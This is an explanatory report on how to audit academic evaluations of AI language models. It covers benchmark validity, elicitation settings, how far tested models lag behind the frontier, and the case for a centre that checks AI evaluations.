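# How to find the flaws in academic evaluations of AI and assess AI progress

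## What academic evaluations of AI are, and the proposal for a centre to check them

An academic evaluation of AI is a study in which researchers give an AI system a set of tasks, score its answers and draw a conclusion about what it can do. Most of these studies now test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The studies come from medicine, law and education as well as computer science, and doctors, journalists and officials read them as evidence about AI in general. The quality of that evidence depends on details that are often missing from the abstract, many of which readers can check without running any tests.

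### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation paper has five parts: a model running under certain settings, a benchmark, a metric, a comparison and a conclusion. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the metric, which researchers use as a proxy for some ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, calls that ability the phenomenon and distinguishes it from the task and the metric.

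Their example is GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 maths problems from the AI company OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out that each person gets six. The metric is exact match, which scores only the final number, so a model can get the point despite bad reasoning or lose it by slipping in the last division.

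Cobbe and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mainly compared two methods. In one, the model gave a single answer. In the other, it wrote 100 candidate solutions and a second model, called a verifier, picked the most promising. They concluded that the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

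That conclusion stays close to the data. Elsewhere the same authors wrote more broadly that the best language models struggle with multi-step mathematical reasoning, and that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem. The remark about the student is an expectation, not a measurement. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they want more clarity where the interpretation extends from maths problems to logical reasoning in general. Much of the work of auditing a paper is noticing where its conclusions go beyond what it tested in this way.

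GSM8K is no longer useful for testing current models, but it is a useful teaching example here. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes many classic reasoning tests in science, maths and coding as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top to be compared.

### What "the model" includes

A score measures how a model performs under particular settings, and the same model can do much better or worse when the settings change.

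The *frontier model* is the most capable model publicly available on a given date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of some 18,500 published evaluations, points out that in early 2023 the frontier meant GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4. By May 2026 it meant GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test of "the best model" in early 2023 was therefore a test of something very different from the best model in May 2026.

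A *reasoning mode* lets a model write out its working before it answers, and evaluators can usually adjust how much working it does. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more working generally raises scores and costs, by amounts that differ between fields. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The GSM8K experiments gave an early hint of the effect. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its steps, but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

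*Tools* are outside programs that a model can call, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic mistakes often led to wrong answers.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out whole tasks instead of answering single questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real problems from software projects, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A reader who saw two such scores without being told about the scaffolds could easily think they came from different models.

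*Elicitation* is everything evaluators do to get a model to show its ability, including the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts. Cobbe and colleagues counted the problems a model solved with one guess, and separately the problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses. The first count measures how reliable the model is and the second measures whether it has the ability at all, but an abstract could report either as "accuracy". The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does under a given set-up and what it does under a good one.

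A set-up can be good without producing the highest score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to elicit ability at the level their question requires. If a hospital wants to know how well a chatbot serves nurses who type hurried one-line questions, then questions like those are the right test. But it would be a mistake to report the result as the limit of what the model can do.

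The history of GSM8K shows how much a conclusion can depend on method. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend from their simpler method, which had no verifier, and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the problems. They called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for better methods. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported a score of 81.5% with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, over seven million times smaller. That model was trained on problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5 and used with a verifier. It would have been a serious mistake to read the 2021 estimate as a fact about language models in general rather than about one way of training them.

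### Errors in both directions

Suppose a hospital team gives 100 written cases to a small, cheap model, with reasoning switched off and no access to medical references. The model names the right illness in 52 cases, specialists do so in 80, and the team concludes that AI cannot diagnose. The result may be accurate for that model under those settings, but the conclusion also covers models and set-ups the team didn't test, and it makes AI look weaker than it is.

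An evaluation can make AI look stronger than it is. Suppose a law faculty takes 100 past exam questions from a public website, tries twenty different prompts on them and reports the best result, 94 correct. It concludes that AI is ready to advise clients. But the questions and their answers may have been in the model's training data. Choosing the best of twenty prompts on the same questions used for the final score also inflates that score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this kind of tuning among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. And exam questions set out the relevant facts, which a lawyer advising a real client would have to sort out first.

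Both cases are invented but plausible. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study much like the hospital's, which leads to a newspaper headline that a clinician reasonably believes. They also caution that a study's conclusion isn't necessarily wrong because it tested a model behind the frontier. A newer model with reasoning and tools might fail the same cases, and nobody will know until somebody reruns the study.

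Faults in a test can make AI agents' scores too high or too low. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined a test in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring rule counts an agent as successful on those if it returns an empty response. An agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, limits on how often an agent could contact the test's websites kept agents from finishing tasks, which lowered their scores. Zhu and colleagues estimated that such faults made scores on the benchmarks they studied too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms.

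So knowing that a paper is flawed isn't enough to know which way to correct its results. Old models and limited elicitation mostly push scores down, while leaked questions and lax scoring mostly push them up. A single paper can have both kinds of flaw, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them, and argues that even bad evaluations carry some information for people who understand what the evaluators tested. That seems right, but it depends heavily on having that understanding.

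### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Scientists have long worried about hype, but the opposite error had no name until Bowman (2021) called it "underclaiming". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* criticised Bowman's fellow researchers in natural language processing for implying that the best systems were significantly less capable than they were.

One of Bowman's cases concerns SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that altering the test passages in ways that would not fool a person could fool the leading systems. The best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder altered set. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 on that set, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Bowman also randomly picked ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019,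 and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have swapped in with little effort, scored 96%.

Another case is a test built from a model's own mistakes. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to make a test on which it scores zero. That score doesn't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use, but Bowman found papers that quote such scores as if they did.

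Bowman's remedy is a rule of thumb that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. The rule deliberately covers only failures, because researchers tend to repeat successes with each new generation of models but seldom repeat failures, so people keep citing old ones.

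Part of the argument is that a company that sees a system working well for its purposes has little reason to believe researchers who insist the system understands nothing. The company may then dismiss the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Bowman also worried that a field that underrates its present systems will prepare badly for the next ones.

Bowman showed that underclaiming happened but not how common it was, because ten papers are a small sample and the other cases are illustrations. Bowman's paper also criticises an example of hype, a well-known 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human parity.

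### Sastry's proposal

Bowman asked authors and reviewers to be more careful. A few months later Girish Sastry, an AI policy researcher, suggested that an institution do the checking. On 27 February 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the FTX Foundation, had announced a competition for project ideas. Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for each new idea it liked enough to add to its list, and people could enter by posting a comment before the deadline of 7 March. Sastry entered with a one-paragraph comment, *A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress* (2022).

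Sastry begins by observing that work on forecasting and evaluating AI progress is spread over many organisations and individuals. In Sastry's view, not all of them have the technical expertise, good epistemic practice (sound habits for forming and testing beliefs) and institutional legitimacy that the work requires. This is milder than a charge of incompetence, since someone could have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a respected professor of medicine might not know what a scaffold is, and a gifted forecaster might have no influence with government ministries.

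Sastry lists five things that a centre could do:

- offer forecasting services to AI groups, or train their staff in "superforecasting", the methods of people with unusually accurate records of prediction;
- write bottom-line reports on how capable a given AI system is;
- host adversarial collaborations, which are studies that people who disagree design together, settling beforehand which tests would decide the matter;
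- point out deficiencies in academic evaluations of AI;
- pioneer "analytic tradecraft" for AI progress.

The last term, "tradecraft", comes from intelligence agencies. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) describes the agencies' analysts as forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights for policymakers. Tradecraft is the set of working rules, partly laid down in official standards, that these analysts use to weigh evidence, state their uncertainty and open their reasoning to checks. Applied to AI, it would mean treating a benchmark score as a careful analyst treats an informant's report, by asking where it came from, what else could explain it and how much confidence it deserves.

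Sastry's idea is not listed among the winners or honourable mentions in *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022). The competition received close to 1,000 submissions, so failing to win is weak evidence against the idea. Beckstead also said that the more concrete ideas had been much more useful, and Sastry's paragraph may have been at a disadvantage because it didn't specify staff, a budget or a first project.

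A larger problem is that Sastry gave no evidence for the diagnosis and no argument that a single centre would do better than many scattered critics. Later work has given the diagnosis some support. As late as January 2026, the American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The case for a centre depends partly on whether an existing body already does the job and on how much skill the checks require, which is best judged by going through them.

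### The order of the checks

An auditor can start with the facts that are quickest to establish: which model the researchers tested, how old it was at the time, and how they set it up and prompted it. Once it is clear what the score describes, the auditor can ask whether the benchmark measures the ability it is named after. The next step is to examine the questions and the answer key, and whether either might have been in the model's training data. After that come the statistics and any comparison with people.

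A paper that passes these checks is still only one piece of evidence. The next step is to weigh it against studies that disagree and state a judgement with as much confidence as the evidence supports. Forecasting extends that judgement to a date when events can prove it right or wrong. The report then turns to Sastry's question of who should do this work, and to how experts who disagree can test their differences.

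## Finding out which model was tested and how old it was

An auditor first needs to know the exact version of the model, the date of the test, the frontier model on that date, and whether the same company already offered a stronger model. The paper should state the version and test date, and the auditor can find the rest in public tables of model releases.

### Version and date

A product name doesn't identify exactly which model was tested. ChatGPT is a service that OpenAI has run on a series of different models, and even "GPT-4" could mean the model of March 2023, a revision from that June or one of two later "Turbo" versions. The auditor needs the identifier that the company uses, such as "gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07", which gives the model, its size and its release date. It is usually in the methods section or a supplement, and it is the first item in VERSIO-AI, a reporting checklist that Gringras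 and Salahshoor propose. If a paper tests several models, the strongest one is the fairest to compare with the frontier.

The test date is the date when the researchers ran the model, which can be a year or more before publication. Most papers don't give it. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in 877 (18.4%) of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. When a paper gives no date, the auditor can still narrow it down, because the test can't have happened before the company released the model or after the authors first posted or submitted the paper. It is better to use that range in the remaining steps than to treat a guessed date in the middle as known.

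### A scale for comparing models

Release dates alone can't show how far behind a model was, because companies release strong and weak models on the same day. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale for comparing models directly. Epoch AI builds it from scores on 41 benchmarks, because any single benchmark would be too easy for new models or too hard for old ones.

Epoch AI joins the benchmarks together with item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

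1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. As *C* rises above *D*, the score climbs towards 100%, and it climbs faster if the slope is steeper. The difficulties are estimated from the data rather than set by hand, which is possible because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a single score means nothing without another to compare it with. A 10-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the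 first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 7-point gap is about six months of progress.

The index measures general ability, so a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its own field. None of the benchmark groups directly covers clinical, legal or teaching work. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes them look better than they are. The values also change as new results come in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECI of 142.0 in the April 2026 data that Gringras and Salahshoor used and 141.80 in September, with a 90% interval from 139.66 to 143.10. Differences of a point or two are therefore too small to matter. A large ECI gap shows that a much stronger general model existed, but not what that model would have scored on the paper's own questions.

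### A worked example

Suppose the invented hospital team from the previous section used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They tested it on their 100 cases on 15 March 2026 and published in August. The following values come from Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the model tested | 15 October 2025 | 142.99 | 139.95–144.46 |
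| Claude Opus 4.5, its stronger sibling | 24 November 2025 | 149.97 | 148.00–152.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best on the test date | 5 February 2026 | 154.98 | 153.30–156.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier on the test date | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 |

The total gap is 158.55 − 142.99 = 15.56 points, or about thirteen months of frontier progress.

Part of this is *tier lag*, which arises when researchers test a weaker model even though a stronger one from the same family is available. Gringras and Salahshoor count a model as a sibling if it was released within 90 days of the tested model. If the tested model is Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 qualifies because it came out 40 days later, but Opus 4.6 came out 113 days later and doesn't. The tier lag is therefore the difference between Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which is 149.97 − 142.99 = 6.98 points.

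The remaining 8.58 points count as *time lag*, though the name is a little misleading. About 5 of those points are Anthropic's progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and the other 3.6 are OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on that day.

The full 15.56-point gap already existed on the day of the test, when the team could in principle have used any of the four models, though a budget, a rule about patient data or an ethics approval may have fixed the choice months earlier. The team couldn't prevent the gap from growing after the test. By August the frontier model was Claude Fable 5, at 162.48, which adds another 3.93 points for anyone who reads the paper as news about current AI.

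### How far behind published studies are

Gringras and Salahshoor carried out this check on a whole literature. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, and found 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned LLMs or the names of well-known models. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named LLM on an applied task and reported a number. They also used it to record which models each paper tested and whether the conclusion was about those models or AI in general. They checked its work by coding a sample by hand.

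For the 12,668 papers with a usable model and date, the median gap between the tested model and the frontier model was 10.45 points. Gringras and Salahshoor compare this with the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which Anthropic released nine months apart. The median gap is about 1.3 times as large. It was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and largest in education, at 12.63. In 17.2% of the papers, the tested model was the frontier model.

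The gap between the tested models and the frontier grew by 4.07 points for each year of publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, and the models researchers tested improved only about two thirds as fast. GPT-4 remained the most common main model until the third quarter of 2025, more than two years after its release, and GPT-4o then took its place.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make a class-level claim, meaning a conclusion about "AI" or "LLMs" in general drawn from tests of particular models. The odds of such a claim rose by 23% a year, while the tested models fell further behind.

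A smaller group of papers had several problems at once. In the four fields where the authors expected a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, fell short on elicitation or on reporting it, and made a class-level claim without comparing AI with people. Under a looser definition, the share is 36.8%.

### How much of the gap is solid

The size of the headline gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Where a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a delay of a year, because the tested model is then compared with older, weaker frontier models.

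They also looked at the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with an ECI score. The median gap there was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress at the recent rate, compared with about nine months for the headline figure. At least a quarter of these papers had no gap. The 746 papers aren't a random sample, since authors who report their dates may also choose models more carefully. But 180 days covers roughly the time from submission to publication and leaves out the months between running a test and submitting the paper, so the true gap for journal articles is probably smaller than the headline figure. For preprints, which can appear soon after the tests, it may be larger. The typical paper probably trails the frontier by between a few points and about ten.

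The growth of the gap is better supported than its size. The gap grew under every delay the authors tried, and also when they replaced the ECI with either of two other scales. On the ECI, the slowest growth under any of these delays was 1.83 points a year.

Identifying the models was also a problem. Of the papers from 2025 and early 2026, 995 appear to use GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just say "ChatGPT", which the authors treated as GPT-3.5 from June 2023. When they matched the name to the date instead, the overall median gap fell to 9.01. The two human coders also agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. The study's protocol called for stopping at that point, but the authors report that they didn't. They have since consistently used the highest-scoring model on each paper's list, and other ways of choosing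 from the list give medians between 10.45 and 14.01.

The median tier lag was 12.63 points among 4,014 papers, but a paper could enter this comparison only if a sibling with a higher ECI existed. The gap therefore had to be positive, and the authors say the test can't show that tier lag exists. The median also depends heavily on one pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of the papers. Their listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, those pairs fall outside the window and the median drops to 8.54.

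Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models, though they had expected to. The gap was 0.29 points *smaller* in those papers than in papers with positive conclusions, and the 95% interval, from −0.79 to +0.20, includes zero. The positive and negative labels were less reliable than the researchers had aimed for, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that critics of AI systematically pick weak models, and optimistic papers seem just as likely to describe old systems.

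The 52.5% figure is a corrected estimate. DeepSeek's raw count was nearer 42%, which the authors adjusted because the model had missed about a quarter of the class-level abstracts in the hand-coded sample. Treating one coder's labels as correct gives 50.2%, and treating the other's as correct gives 58.6%. The figure also doesn't measure how many claims are unjustified, since a statement about LLMs counts the same whether it rests on a dozen frontier models or a single cheap one.

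The most important limit, covered in the previous section, is the authors' caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They reran none of the studies.

### Old models in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured lag in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. For the 5,775 records where they could calculate the lag, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest model named in the study to the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 (about eighteen months).

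Some of this rise was bound to happen, because a model that gets no further updates ages by one quarter every quarter, and the lag grows unless researchers switch to newer models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. Switching to newer models offset about 56% of the increase that ageing alone would have caused.

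They found that randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and which doctors trust most, often tested old models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model whose release date could be identified, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. The share among preprints was 15.6%.

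Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials look out of date because researchers chose discontinued models when they could have chosen better ones, not because trials are slow. If slowness were the cause, they reason, trials of model families that were still getting new versions should also lag behind other studies of those families. They found a difference of only 0.02 quarters.

That comparison includes only 22 trials, as the authors acknowledge, and they say the result doesn't rule out some effect of slowness. The way they measured lag is a bigger problem, because it hides the delay they were looking for. They dated each model family by its latest release before the trial was published. A trial that used the original GPT-4 in spring 2023 and came out in June 2025 would therefore count as a test of GPT-4.1, released that same quarter, with a lag of zero. Eleven of the 22 trials name GPT-4.

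The discontinued group has a similar problem. The analysis used software that counted any mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which its table lists as last updated in early 2023. A 2025 trial that used GPT-4o but wrote only "ChatGPT" in its abstract would land in this group. So would a trial that began in spring 2023 with a then-current model and took two years to publish. The analysis would record that second team as having chosen an old model, when it had made a reasonable choice and published slowly.

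The release table also introduces an error because it contains no releases from 2026. A study published that spring gets a lag of at least two quarters even if it tested the newest Claude or Gemini, which inflates the last point of the trend.

The case for blaming the lag on model choice is therefore weak, and slow trials remain a good explanation for at least part of it. But much of the randomised evidence is indeed hard to tie to any current model. Only half of the randomised trials gave enough detail in the title or abstract to identify the model version, against 83.4% of studies that compared several models. Two of the authors' suggestions make sense whatever causes the lag. Researchers could commit in the trial protocol to the newest model available at registration, or they could treat the model as replaceable and swap in a newer one during the trial.

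### The Oxford health-advice study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether high scores on medical licensing exams carry over to ordinary people asking for help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Participants were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. The researchers concluded that the high scores don't carry over, and wrote on the project's website that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". Participants often gave the chatbot incomplete information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers.

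Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports an objection from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. The study covered only three models, and by the time it came out, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

Bean, Payne and colleagues name the models in their abstract, which is better than most papers do. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and scores 128.80 on the ECI, and the Llama 3 models score lower. The preprint was posted in April 2025, so the sessions took place between May 2024 and April 2025. The gap between GPT-4o and the frontier model changed a lot over that period. It was zero in early June 2024, when GPT-4o was the frontier model, and 13.87 points in January 2025, after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. By the time the journal published the paper on 9 February 2026, the gap had grown to 27.42 points. An auditor would narrow such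 a range using recruitment dates, which trials usually report.

So the researchers may well have chosen a leading model, and most of the distance Roose noticed could have built up later. The objection doesn't show that the trial was badly designed. It does count against the line about terrible doctors, which uses the present tense and covers every chatbot. (Release dates trip up journalists too. Axios places Llama 4 in 2024, while Epoch AI dates it to April 2025.)

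The first of three replies to Roose is that good trials take time. Researchers can't recruit more than a thousand people in a week, and peer review delayed the final version of this paper until ten months after the preprint. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Recruitment and peer review explain the delay, but they don't make the result current. They are a reason to post preprints early and put the test date in the abstract.

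The second reply is that the frontier is the wrong comparison for a study of the public, since many people use free or older models. A study of what people get from a quick question to a chatbot should indeed test models like GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026 and which scores 143.56, 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. But GPT-5.5 Instant still scores almost 15 points above GPT-4o. The reply justifies testing the models that people use now, which also change, though more slowly than the frontier.

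The third reply is that outside checks are too scarce to throw away. Groups such as Epoch AI run their own tests, so Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, went too far when she told Axios that the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies. But few of these groups run randomised trials with members of the public. Companies release models faster than anyone can run a trial, so if critics could dismiss every trial as soon as a new model came out, no trial could ever count against a product.

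### What a result on an old model still proves

Past successes are better evidence about current models than past failures. If a 2024 model could do a task under fair conditions, a much stronger 2026 model probably can too, although companies sometimes release an update that is worse at something. A failure in 2024 only shows that the 2024 model failed. This difference justifies Bowman's rule from the previous section that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed.

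A failure found in an old model can still be worth knowing about. It shows how the AI people were using at the time behaved, which matters to a court or regulator investigating harm from that period. It also gives a baseline for measuring progress if someone runs the same test on a newer model.

Some findings depend less than others on which model was tested. For example, people leave out important symptoms when they describe an illness. This is partly due to the people themselves, so it will probably still be true next year. But whether a chatbot notices the omission and asks a follow-up question could change with the next release. The Oxford trial measured the two together, so its results alone can't show how much a newer model would help.

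A rerun is needed when someone wants to use an old failure to make a claim about current AI and a decision depends on the answer. The case for a rerun is stronger if the tested model is far behind current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor count a paper as too far behind at 12 points, which is about the average step between major generations in four pairs of models they examined. Nobody has tested whether conclusions tend to change at that distance, so the threshold is only a convenient one. A smaller gap can matter just as much if a new kind of ability has arrived in between, as reasoning modes did in late 2024. No rerun is needed if the paper's claim is only about the model it tested, or if the decision is about a product that still runs on that model.

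Some evaluations are much easier to rerun than others. The hospital team could give its 100 written cases to a frontier model in an afternoon, and if the score rose from 52 to 85, its conclusion that AI cannot diagnose would no longer hold. Rerunning the Oxford trial would take more work. Bean, Payne and colleagues concluded that benchmarks and simulated patients fail to predict what happens with real users, so giving the ten scenarios to a newer model on its own wouldn't answer their main question. Someone would have to recruit people again, perhaps a few hundred, and test them with a single current model. Until then, the accurate summary is that three models from 2024 served the public poorly as medical advisers, and that it isn't known whether current ones do better.

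## Checking how the model was set up and prompted

The ECI gap from the previous section doesn't account for how the researchers set up the model. As Gringras and Salahshoor explain, the index uses the best score each model has reached on a benchmark across settings, so it reflects the model near its strongest. If the hospital team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched off, its system was probably weaker than an ECI of 142.99 suggests and more than 15.56 points behind the frontier, though the index can't be used to calculate how much more.

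### The settings to look for

An auditor should check the model's reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffold, prompt, sampling settings, number of attempts and limit on answer length.

Reasoning usually helps most on problems that take several steps, and may add nothing on easy ones. A paper that says only that reasoning was on leaves the setup unclear, since many models offer several levels of effort. Cost is one reason researchers leave reasoning off or set it low. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a frontier model at high effort costs 10 to 100 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company.

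Tools matter when a task needs facts the model doesn't have or calculations it can't do reliably. Which tools it has depends partly on whether the researchers used a chat app or the company's developer interface. Apps such as ChatGPT come with web search and a code interpreter, while a model called through the developer interface generally has only the tools the researchers switch on. A scaffold matters for longer tasks because it lets a coding agent run the tests, see what failed and try again, when it might otherwise have to get everything right in a single pass.

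The prompt's instructions, worked examples and answer format all affect scores. If a scoring script accepts only a single letter and the model writes a sentence containing the right letter, the script may mark it wrong. The auditor should look for the prompt's exact text, because a description such as "we asked the model for a diagnosis" leaves out most of these details.

A model picks each token partly at random, a process called sampling, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work on mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in which sampling settings, random seeds, prompt formatting and hardware were enough to change which model scored highest.

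The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. The 89% is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked, as a programmer with automatic tests often can. A patient given ten different diagnoses can't tell which one is right, and so should care about the 20%.

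The output limit caps how many tokens the model may write. Reasoning can use up much of that limit, and a model that reaches it before giving its final answer normally scores zero for the question. In a table of results, that zero looks the same as a zero for a wrong answer.

If the paper leaves out a setting, the auditor can look in the supplement and the published code, or write to the authors. If none of these helps, the auditor should record the setting as "unknown" rather than assume it was off.

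### How seldom papers report them

Most papers leave out at least one of these settings. Among 524 full texts that tested models with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 111 (21.2%) stated whether it was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools reported on tool use. Far more papers (71.9%) described their prompting strategy in some form.

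Of 3,052 full texts, only 36 (1.18%) reported every configuration item that applied to their model. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers did. The share rose from 0.60% of papers published in 2023 to 3.00% of those from early 2026.

These figures have limits. Gringras and Salahshoor could get readable full texts for only about a quarter of their papers, and medicine and education are overrepresented among them. The 1.18% is also a strict measure, because a paper fails if it omits a single item. Some omissions are probably harmless. A team that gave its model no tools may have seen no reason to say so, in which case the low figure for tool use reflects a reporting habit rather than a hidden advantage or handicap.

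But the general pattern also shows up in an audit that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, in which Ko and colleagues (2025) checked 159 studies of LLMs in leading medical journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% dealt with randomness in the answers and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. So leading journals seem to get authors to name the model, but do much less to get them to describe its set-up.

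A paper can report its settings fully and still have chosen them badly. Gringras and Salahshoor's measure would count a clumsy prompt as disclosed if the paper described it in full. They also didn't track which model graded the answers in studies where one model grades another's work.

### From 80.8% to 9.9% on a coding test

Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified, the test made of real software problems, to illustrate how much the settings could matter when combined. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over 25 trials with reasoning at its maximum. They then apply nine downgrades, each of which multiplies the score by a fraction, and end at 9.9%. The table gives the four largest known steps and groups the rest. The running scores come from multiplying the rounded fractions.

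| Downgrade | What the estimate rests on | Fraction kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 against Claude Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Model tier | Claude Opus 4 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| Tools | Models from different companies with matched scaffolds | 0.69 | 23.4% |
| Five other steps together | Estimates from the nearest published experiments | 0.42 | 9.9% |

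Small losses from individual settings compound. If nine settings each keep 95% of a model's performance, together they keep 63%. If each keeps 90%, together they keep 39%. A study can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can do, even if each choice looks reasonable.

But the 9.9% itself deserves very little weight. Gringras and Salahshoor present it as an illustration and never ran a model in the final set-up. They interpolated six of the nine steps from experiments on something similar. The other three use measured scores, but each also changes the model. The step labelled "reasoning" compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, so it includes whatever else Anthropic improved between the two.

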